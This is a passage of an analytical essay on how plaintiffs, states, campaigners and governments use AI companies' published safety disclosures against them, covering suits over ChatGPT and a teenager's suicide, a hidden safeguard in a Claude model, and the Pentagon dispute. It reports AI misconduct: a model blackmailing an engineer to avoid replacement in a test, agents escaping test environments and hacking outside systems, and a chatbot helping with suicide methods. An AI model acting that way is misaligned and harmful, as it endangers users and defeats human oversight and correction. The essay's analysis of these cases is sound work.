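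The Model Spec is damaging even on the narrower reading. OpenAI instructed ChatGPT never to quit a conversation about mental health, and in the logs the Raines quote, it stayed in conversations where Adam discussed methods and plans. The Raines also note that ChatGPT refuses outright to reproduce copyrighted books, which helps them argue that a safer design was feasible. A jury could compare the instruction with the logs and decide whether ChatGPT did what OpenAI had told it to do. If OpenAI had kept its rules private, the family would have needed discovery to make that comparison.

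The Raines' least accurate use of a disclosure is to quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" as though it described the model Adam used. OpenAI published that statement on 29 April 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. By Carrier's account, the update came a few days after 17 April and lasted about a week. Adam had died on 11 April, so the statement was about a version he never used. GPT-4o may well have flattered users before the update, and Adam's logs are evidence that it did.

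### Florida's complaint

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, makes the same mistake when it applies the statement about flattery to Adam Raine and four other ChatGPT users. Florida's lawyers also copy a passage about rushed safety testing almost word for word from the Raines' complaint, including a claim that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required evaluation by "post-PhD professionals" and outside auditors for high-risk systems. But the team responsible for that framework assesses catastrophic risks, according to both complaints, so the framework is a poor guide to how OpenAI should have tested conversations about suicide.

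Florida is suing OpenAI mainly under the state's consumer protection statute, so it needs promises that turned out to be false, and most of those it cites come from OpenAI's advertising. Florida opens its complaint with OpenAI's web page on parental controls and responds, "Not so." Later pages cover social media posts aimed at parents, and campaigns that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. Florida's evidence that the product falls short comes mainly from outside studies, news reports and other people's lawsuits.

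OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the main exception. Florida quotes it, with an ellipsis in the middle, as acknowledging that the model "may generate undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes". The Florida Attorney General concludes that OpenAI has known for years that its product was advising users on how to commit dangerous acts. That conclusion goes too far, because warning that a model may give such advice does not mean the company knew it was giving it to customers. Several of the deaths in the complaint also involved a later model.

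The quotation is also hard to reconcile with Florida's claim that OpenAI made "no effort" to tell the public about ChatGPT's dangers, because OpenAI put the report on its public website. Florida's best reply is that few parents read technical reports, while many see advertisements that promise safety.

Florida's lawyers are also careless with Altman's words. They quote him defending the release of AI systems "while the stakes are relatively low", and respond that "the stakes aren't low". The Raines' fuller quotation shows that Altman had just said "of course the stakes increase and there are big challenges", which Florida replaced with an ellipsis.

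### Using what a company left out

A plaintiff can also use a gap in a company's disclosures. Jane Doe's *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in April, alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her former boyfriend, who stalked and threatened her. In August 2025 OpenAI's automated safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it. An employee reviewed the account the next day and decided the deactivation was a mistake, so OpenAI restored it. Doe reported him to OpenAI in November. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026.

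Doe's lawyers write in a footnote that OpenAI never disclosed this weapons flag in its system cards, model specifications, policies or safety documents. They infer from the flag that weapons content must be widespread on ChatGPT, which does not follow, because a company has good reason to watch for even a rare event that could kill thousands of people. Anthropic openly describes its own filters for chemical and biological weapons. The footnote is more useful as evidence that people outside OpenAI could not know what it monitored or what it did when its system raised an alarm.

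Doe does not have the man's chat logs. She relies on reports that ChatGPT wrote for him, his own descriptions of the conversations, and emails to and from OpenAI that he copied to her. Much of her case therefore depends on what her stalker shared with her. Carrier has her daughter's logs and builds most of the story from them. To show that OpenAI made GPT-4o more human-like, she quotes release notes in which OpenAI promised responses that were "more natural, audience-aware, and tailored". OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep publishing notes like these even if plaintiffs use them in lawsuits.

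### Where the allegations come from

The table sorts the main factual allegations in the Raine and Florida complaints by source. An allegation with several sources appears once, under the source that contributes most.

| Main source | Raine | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety disclosures | 5: single-question testing; weaker safeguards in long conversations; the May 2024 rule change; the February 2025 rule change; flattery | 1: knowledge that models may advise on crimes |
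| Users' chats | 4: help with suicide methods; drawing Adam away from his family; flagged messages without intervention; rising use | 3: Adam Raine's death; the 2025 shooting at Florida State University; other deaths and violence |
| Press reports based on leaks or unnamed insiders | 1: one week of safety testing for GPT-4o | 3: one week of safety testing for GPT-4o; little computing power for safety research; Altman's alleged dishonesty |
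| Named former insiders | 2: products taking priority over safety; Altman's alleged dishonesty | 1: products taking priority over safety |
| Advertising, product features and other company statements | 3: memory and human-like manner; ability to end conversations; weak parental controls | 3: promises of safety; weak age checks; collection of children's data |
| Outside research | 0 | 5: factual errors; bad medical advice; harm to teenagers; flattery; weaker thinking skills |
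| **Total** | **15** | **16** |

Published safety disclosures are the main source for a third of the Raines' allegations and for one of Florida's sixteen. Someone else might divide the allegations differently, but the gap would probably remain. Some entries are also ambiguous. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and they cite OpenAI's claim that the tool is up to 99.8% accurate. They also say the tool scored his last photograph, of a noose, at 0% for self-harm risk. A jury might take that score as a sign that the published accuracy figure was misleading, or that OpenAI's systems gave the company less warning than the family believes.

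The chat logs show what ChatGPT wrote to Adam, while the Model Spec and system card that the Raines cite are evidence of what OpenAI decided and how it tested the product. Without those two documents, the family could still prove what happened in the conversations and cite former employees on rushed testing. But it would have much less evidence that OpenAI made a deliberate choice, which matters most for punitive damages. The family would probably have no case without the logs. The Raines write that ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched their son's devices.

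The chats in Florida's complaint come from three other complaints: the Raines' original, one that the widow of a Florida State victim filed in May 2026, and one from November 2025 over the suicide of a man named Joshua Enneking. Florida doesn't use the estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025 of how many users showed signs of serious mental distress, although they would have supported its argument that the danger was widespread. Its complaint would be much the same if OpenAI had published no safety disclosures.

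### What has followed so far

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. The timing suggests the lawsuit contributed to the decision, although publicity about a teenager's death might have been enough by itself. The Raines call the controls cosmetic because parents have to find them and turn them on, and because a *Washington Post* reporter bypassed them within minutes.

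On 28 September 2026, Florida asked the court to halt OpenAI's development of new models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training of its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had additional safeguards in place. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post that relays the Reuters story.

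OpenAI therefore stopped some of its most important work without a ruling against it on that motion. It is harder to say that safety disclosures held the company accountable here. The spokesperson described the order of events but did not give the reason for the pause, and OpenAI had other problems by then, including AI agents that had reportedly escaped its systems in July and hacked another company's platform. Even if Florida's lawsuit did cause the pause, the state had based its June complaint mostly on chats, press reports and outside research.

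On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately. They want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want courts to restrict self-improving models unless the models are shown to be aligned with human values. Fortune's headline, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), refers to the states' complaints about AI agents that hack computers.

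OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It also asked for rules for the entire industry, "not just one company", according to Newsroom America. The claim that OpenAI failed to disclose known risks gives developers a reason to publish more, since a clear and prominent warning would be a partial defence.

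### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing the most advanced AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, The Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and Irreplaceable Education Fund. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the lawsuit's target as systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. Reuters reported that the order would bar further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

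They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks) or superintelligence
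- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. The hacking claim is the most conventional, because the law already forbids breaking into computers. No statute makes it a crime to build artificial general intelligence, so the nonprofits must show that doing so breaks some other rule or is unfair because of what might happen. Private plaintiffs under this law must also show they lost money or property, which is difficult if the main harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

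The complaint opens with five incidents. AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked an outside platform. Agents also tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. The fourth incident is the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and in the fifth an Anthropic model got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs cite news reports for the last four.

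The nonprofits also cite remarks by executives. They quote Altman as saying in 2015 that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX compared developing AI to summoning a demon. These remarks support the nonprofits' claim that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* summarises it.

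Few of these quotations come from safety disclosures. Of the first fifteen footnotes, twelve cite news outlets, magazines or an article from a Stanford institute. The other three cite an OpenAI guide that defines an AI agent, a 2015 post on Altman's personal blog, and a share-offering document from Anthropic. Google DeepMind published a long paper on how artificial general intelligence could cause severe harm, but the nonprofits cite a *Fortune* article about it instead.

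Because the nonprofits and Florida took the same 2015 remark by Altman from different secondary sources, they quote it in slightly different words. More importantly, Altman made the remark several months before OpenAI was founded, and the nonprofits have not sued him personally, so they may struggle to use it as OpenAI's own statement. Florida is in a better position because it has named him as a defendant.

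Anthropic's share-offering document is more solid evidence because it is a recent, formal statement by the company itself. On 10 November, two days before the nonprofits sued, Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Anthropic as warning in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk. But the warning describes how bad a catastrophe could be, not how likely one is, and securities law gives companies strong reasons to include such warnings.

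By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling. Meta declined to comment to Reuters, and the other companies did not immediately reply.

### Does admitting a danger mean having to stop?

Irreplaceable Education Fund argues the companies themselves say that their technology could cause a catastrophe, that they do not fully understand their systems, and that they cannot reliably control them. It concludes that the companies must stop, because the systems already cause harm and are becoming more capable.

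The argument has some intuitive force. If a bus company's engineers report that the brakes may fail, the company can't keep carrying passengers and ask for credit for the report. But the engineers' report is about the company's own buses, while Amodei's 25% is an estimate of how AI might turn out for the whole world, including what rival companies, governments and criminals do with it. Stopping Anthropic might remove only a small part of that risk, and Amodei could believe without contradiction that a careful developer reduces it. The nonprofits partly answer this by suing five developers at once, although an order against those five would not bind developers in other countries.

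A company's statements about its own systems are more relevant than its executives' warnings about the end of the world, and they are often less alarming. Few judges would shut Anthropic down over its February judgement that the risk of sabotage by its models was "very low but not negligible". Incidents are better evidence than either, because an agent breaking out of a test environment is a failure of control, whatever anyone predicted. The nonprofits also say that science and independent experts support their claims. The executives' warnings are hardly necessary if the experts and the incidents can justify an injunction, and are too speculative to make up the difference otherwise.

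The order the nonprofits want would not directly punish the most candid company most, though that is one worry about their argument. They want it to stop Meta just as much as Anthropic, even though the warning they quote from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is much milder than Amodei's. Zuckerberg said that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including misuse for hacking or biological harm and the need to keep humanity in control.

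The worry that lawsuits penalize disclosure is more serious when it comes to proof. All five incidents at the start of the complaint involve OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceX may have had fewer such incidents, or they may have looked less hard or reported less, and readers can't tell which from the complaint's opening. Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip itself and published an account of it. If a judge stopped only the companies with well-documented failures, a company that had never looked for failures could continue. A judge could reduce this unfairness by considering what each company should have known as well as what it admitted, but the nonprofits would then need expensive evidence from outside the companies.

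Developers can also be sued for disclosing too little. Eight states are suing OpenAI partly for failing to disclose risks, and Doe's lawyers use the absence of a weapons flag from its system cards against it. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, a group of AI users claims that four developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down together. A developer that warns about its technology can therefore be sued both for continuing to develop it and for agreeing with rivals to slow down.

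If these cases do make companies more guarded, the harm will depend on what they stop publishing. Executives could give fewer interviews about the end of the world without depriving ChatGPT's users of any information about the product. Withholding test results would do more harm. If OpenAI had left the 73.5% score out of its system card, parents, researchers and the Raines' lawyers would have had only the 100% score.

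## How campaigners, critics and governments use safety disclosures outside court

Many people who use a company's safety disclosures against it never go to court. They post on social media, write to regulators, organise open letters or, if they work for a government, stop buying the company's products. They don't need an injured client or admissible evidence, so they can act much faster than someone bringing a lawsuit. However, no judge checks their quotations against the rest of the document.

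### A hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, readers of a system card got Anthropic to change Claude Fable 5 within about two days. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. It shares its weights with Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but has extra safeguards for the general public. If a user asks for help with something like hacking or dangerous biology, a filter passes the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice.

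Anthropic had also added a filter for people building advanced AI models, and this one worked without notifying users. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the paragraph about it from the 319-page card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would still answer questions on topics such as training infrastructure or AI chip design, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful. The methods it listed were modifying the prompt, applying steering vectors (changes to the model's internal activity that push it towards certain behaviour), and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

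Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, a risk it had discussed in its February risk report. Its terms of service also banned customers from using Claude to build competing models.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an "under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its own best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

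These critics were right that the safeguard was hidden, because Anthropic had written that it was "not visible to the user". Others went beyond what the card said. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, joked that Fable would become "a bit dumb" about the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease. The filter's stated targets were much narrower, although users could not check that it stayed within them.

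Anthropic apologised and told *Wired*, "We made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a longer statement giving the company's reasons. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which had let the company release the model quickly with few false alarms. Under the new arrangement, requests that trigger the filter go to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice every time.

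This is good evidence of an accountability effect. Anthropic had chosen the hidden version deliberately and had only just released it, so without the criticism it probably would not have abandoned the hidden version that week. The critics also needed the card to learn about it, and Anthropic could have avoided the episode by leaving out one paragraph. Very few users would have received the affected answers, and a user who got a poor answer about chip design could not have told whether it had been deliberately limited or was the best Fable 5 could give.

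The correction left the restriction itself in place, although Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card posted on the forum LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop rivals from using the model this way, but called the original approach a serious mistake. Anthropic also warned that the change might cause its filters to catch more harmless requests while it refined them.

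On 11 June Anthropic published a revised card with a log of its edits. The new description of the safeguard omits the three methods, but Anthropic kept a section on how the old version might have affected the model's welfare, labelled as describing the earlier design. Early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures that looked like distress, though the version Anthropic launched did not increase the signs of distress. Without the log, a new reader would struggle to tell what the argument had been about.

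Anthropic disabled both models the next day, but for a different reason. The US government had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways of getting around the models' safety controls.

### Holding companies to their published promises

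Critics can also compare a company's conduct with its promises. In California, a mismatch can break the law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking that law, just after the company released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks.

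The Midas Project believed that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

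Before the Midas Project complained, OpenAI had written in the system card that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous and might give the impression that High cybersecurity capability alone triggered the safeguards for internal use. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 analysis of the framework, gives some support to both sides. It lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for large-scale internal use of models with High cybersecurity capability, without mentioning autonomy, but qualifies this with "probably". So ten months before the dispute, an outside reader leaned towards the Midas Project's interpretation but wasn't sure of it.

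Even on OpenAI's interpretation, the company needed good reason to think the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also reported in the card that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This supports the group's case, but OpenAI does not say there how much the testers guided the model, so the result does not prove autonomy.

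The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Before the accusation, OpenAI had promised in the card to make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, which would narrow the commitment. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as setting a very low floor, under which a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it, but may change it as needed. A company that finds a gap between its promise and its conduct can therefore lawfully weaken the promise for its next model, though not retroactively. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing this model.

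British legislators had made a similar complaint about Google, though they had no law like SB 53 to rely on. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies signed voluntary commitments to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in what it called an experimental release, but it published a model card only about three weeks later and a fuller report after that. That August, 60 members of the British Parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its commitments. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to say when it would publish safety reports. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

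The legislators only had to compare the dates, which anyone could do without interpreting a difficult technical passage. The disagreement was about whether an "experimental" release counts as a release if the public can use it. It should count, because the users face the same risks whatever the company calls it.

US state officials have also criticised OpenAI over the July incident in which an escaped agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 4 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was isolated. They cited news reports by Reuters and Tom's Hardware, although OpenAI itself had revealed the hack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because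 of the episode, but the hack alone could explain that change. Iowa was one of eight states that sued OpenAI ten weeks later.

### The blackmail test

Some disclosures become examples in political arguments that have little to do with the product. In May 2025 Anthropic published the system card for its model Claude Opus 4, which included a blackmail test. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new model would share its values.

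Anthropic explained in the card that it had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail someone or accept being replaced. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% figure shows that training had not removed the behaviour and that heavy pressure could bring it out, but it does not measure how often Claude blackmails people in general.

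Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the test to argue for regulation in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. He opposed the ban in a *New York Times* article, "Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook", and called for a national transparency rule instead. He opened by asking readers to imagine that a chatbot was blackmailing them, then explained that the behaviour came from a deliberately extreme experiment, which he compared to testing an aircraft in a wind tunnel. The article as a whole was accurate, though someone who read only the opening would have got the wrong idea.

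Sceptics can use the same details to argue that the danger is exaggerated. If researchers have to invent an affair and close off every other option before a model misbehaves, the result may reflect the researchers' choices more than the model. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was frightening people to get rules that would suit it. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, not to the blackmail test, but a staged test with an alarming result fits his accusation well.

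The wind tunnel comparison partly answers this objection, because engineers do learn from conditions that passengers never experience. But engineers also know how tunnel results relate to real flight, and nobody has a comparable way to calculate how often an AI model at work will face something like the blackmail scenario. The test is therefore a poor basis for predicting how common such behaviour will be in real use, though it is a good reason to look for it.

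The sceptics' best evidence that the test was contrived was Anthropic's own description of how it had set up the scenario. They would have had a harder time making that argument if Anthropic had published only the 84% figure. A year later, Anthropic gave them more material with the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. Goldman reported that Dean Ball, a former White House policy adviser, had written that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

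### Anthropic's warnings turned against it

Other critics take Anthropic's warnings seriously and complain that the company does not act on them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), summarises nine objections to Anthropic's conduct that Calvin published in October 2026. Several were about the company's growth, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Two were about its safety frameworks. One was that Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control. The other was that the separate framework it keeps for SB 53 was weaker, with no binding provisions on models that only its staff use.

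Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better. He countered by listing things the company had done for safety to its own disadvantage, which by Mowshowitz's account included its "extensive reports and cards". He mainly argued that a careful company is much more effective at raising industry standards if it is among the leaders. He wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism "basically every day".

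On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as well as people who want AI to develop faster. In its newsletter "AISN #86" (November 2026), the Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

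People who disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous could sign the same statement because it accused Anthropic of inconsistency, and that accusation does not depend on whether the warnings are true. Anthropic's documents largely support the accusation, since the company did drop the commitments.

It is harder to conclude from this that Anthropic is unsafe. Amodei could reply that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers would be left in the lead. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available and still not be good enough, in which case both sides may be right. The accusation also works only against a company that has made promises, so a rival that had never committed to pausing could race just as hard without having its old policy quoted against it.

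### The Pentagon and Claude's constitution

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms that prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued in emails to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for either use, and he discussed the same dangers in an essay and a newspaper interview. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

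On 26 February 2026 Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Congress had created that designation for use against adversaries who might sabotage or subvert national security systems. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

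Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, defended the designation on CNBC by citing Claude's constitution, a document Anthropic published in January that describes the values and priorities it trains its models to have. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes Michael objecting to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution". He argued that such preferences could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour. He also called the constitution the model's "soul", a name from an earlier version that a user had discovered in late 2025.

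Michael's worry has some basis. Anthropic trains values into its models, and no customer can fully inspect the result. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. But the two restrictions in dispute were contract terms that did not depend on the constitution, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The constitution also applies to Anthropic's general-access models, as the company explained in "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026), whereas the Pentagon had been using a separate line called Claude Gov.

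Michael gave the government's official reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. He said that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also said that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms and had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The court's summary of the memo does not mention the constitution, and the closest the quoted passages come to it is the phrase "hidden biases".

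On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not access its models once the Pentagon installed them. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It still argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before installation to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", an argument similar to what Michael had said on television.

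The court did not believe this was the real motive. Two days after writing the memo, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on a new model. The court concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. It also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process and misused the supply-chain law.

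To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the government's actions would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking. The government did not contest this point. The court cited the threat to Anthropic's business, as well as briefs from outsiders. In one, 38 people who work on AI wrote that the punishment discouraged professional debate about the risks of advanced systems. In another, trade associations described their members' fear of similar treatment.

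This finding supports the idea of a chilling effect, but it is about how an ordinary speaker would react, and nobody measured how much information companies withheld. The speech in question was mostly Amodei's criticism of government policy, but it included a safety disclosure, his public statement that some military uses were beyond what today's AI can do safely and reliably. Developers have reason to worry about telling the public where their products are likely to fail if the government treats that as hostility.

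A federal appeals court reached a different conclusion on 25 September, upholding by two votes to one a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under another law, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. If influence includes training, every AI developer has this ability, whether or not it publishes the values it trains into its models. Publishing them at least lets a customer object before signing a contract.

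### Which critics needed the document

Anthropic would probably have faced the same designation if it had never published the constitution. The Pentagon started asking for new terms months before the constitution came out, and the district court attributed the punishment to Amodei's public criticism. Michael gave television viewers a vivid reason for a decision Hegseth had already made, whether or not his remark accurately described the contract dispute.

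The attorneys general could also have managed without OpenAI's own account of its agent's attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face could have reported it. Amodei could have found another example for his article if Anthropic had left the blackmail test out of its system card. People were already arguing over AI regulation, and both sides could make their case without reading the test closely.

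The Midas Project depended much more on the documents. Its accusation rests on comparing a framework with a system card, and the accusation fails if the group misread the disputed clause. The Center for AI Safety needed both Anthropic's old policy and its new one to show that the company had dropped a commitment. Reading the documents accurately gave both groups a credible accusation, but neither could force the company it accused to act.

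Lambert and the other critics of Fable 5 had no formal power either, yet they got what they wanted on the main point within days. They were Anthropic's customers and colleagues in the field, the problem was specific, and the company could fix it without withdrawing the model. They were the only critics discussed here who would almost certainly have had nothing to complain about if the developer had disclosed nothing.

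The harm to Anthropic had little to do with how much the critics relied on its disclosures. Anthropic told the district court that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the government's measures stood. That dispute would have happened without the constitution. The paragraph about the hidden safeguard led Anthropic to apologize and do some engineering work, and it lost an unknown amount of trust.

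## What securities law shows about disclosure under threat of lawsuits

Nobody can measure how much trust Anthropic lost over Fable 5, but when a listed company disappoints its investors, their loss can be measured within hours by the fall in the share price, and lawyers can base a lawsuit on it. American investors have sued companies over their public statements for decades, and accounting researchers have studied how the companies respond. Most of this research is about profit forecasts, not safety, but it is the longest record of what companies disclose when they know that opponents will read it.

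Investors have also started to sue over AI. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) counts seven such suits in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The investors typically accuse a company of claiming AI abilities it did not have, or of selling an AI product that did not perform as advertised.

### What investors have to prove

The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers false statements and true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Investors who sue under it have to prove that the falsehood or omission was material, meaning important to investors, that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and that the deception caused them to lose money.

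The rule does not require a company to disclose everything investors would like to know. According to *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, a company has to add a fact only if its existing statements would mislead without it. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. Vague optimism is rarely material. A company is reckless only if it knew of the danger of misleading people, or if the danger was so obvious that it must have known, which is a much higher standard than carelessness.

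The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made these suits harder to bring. A complaint now has to set out specific facts that support a strong inference that the defendant knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors have to find those facts before discovery, often from former employees and news reports.

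### Warnings about things that have already happened

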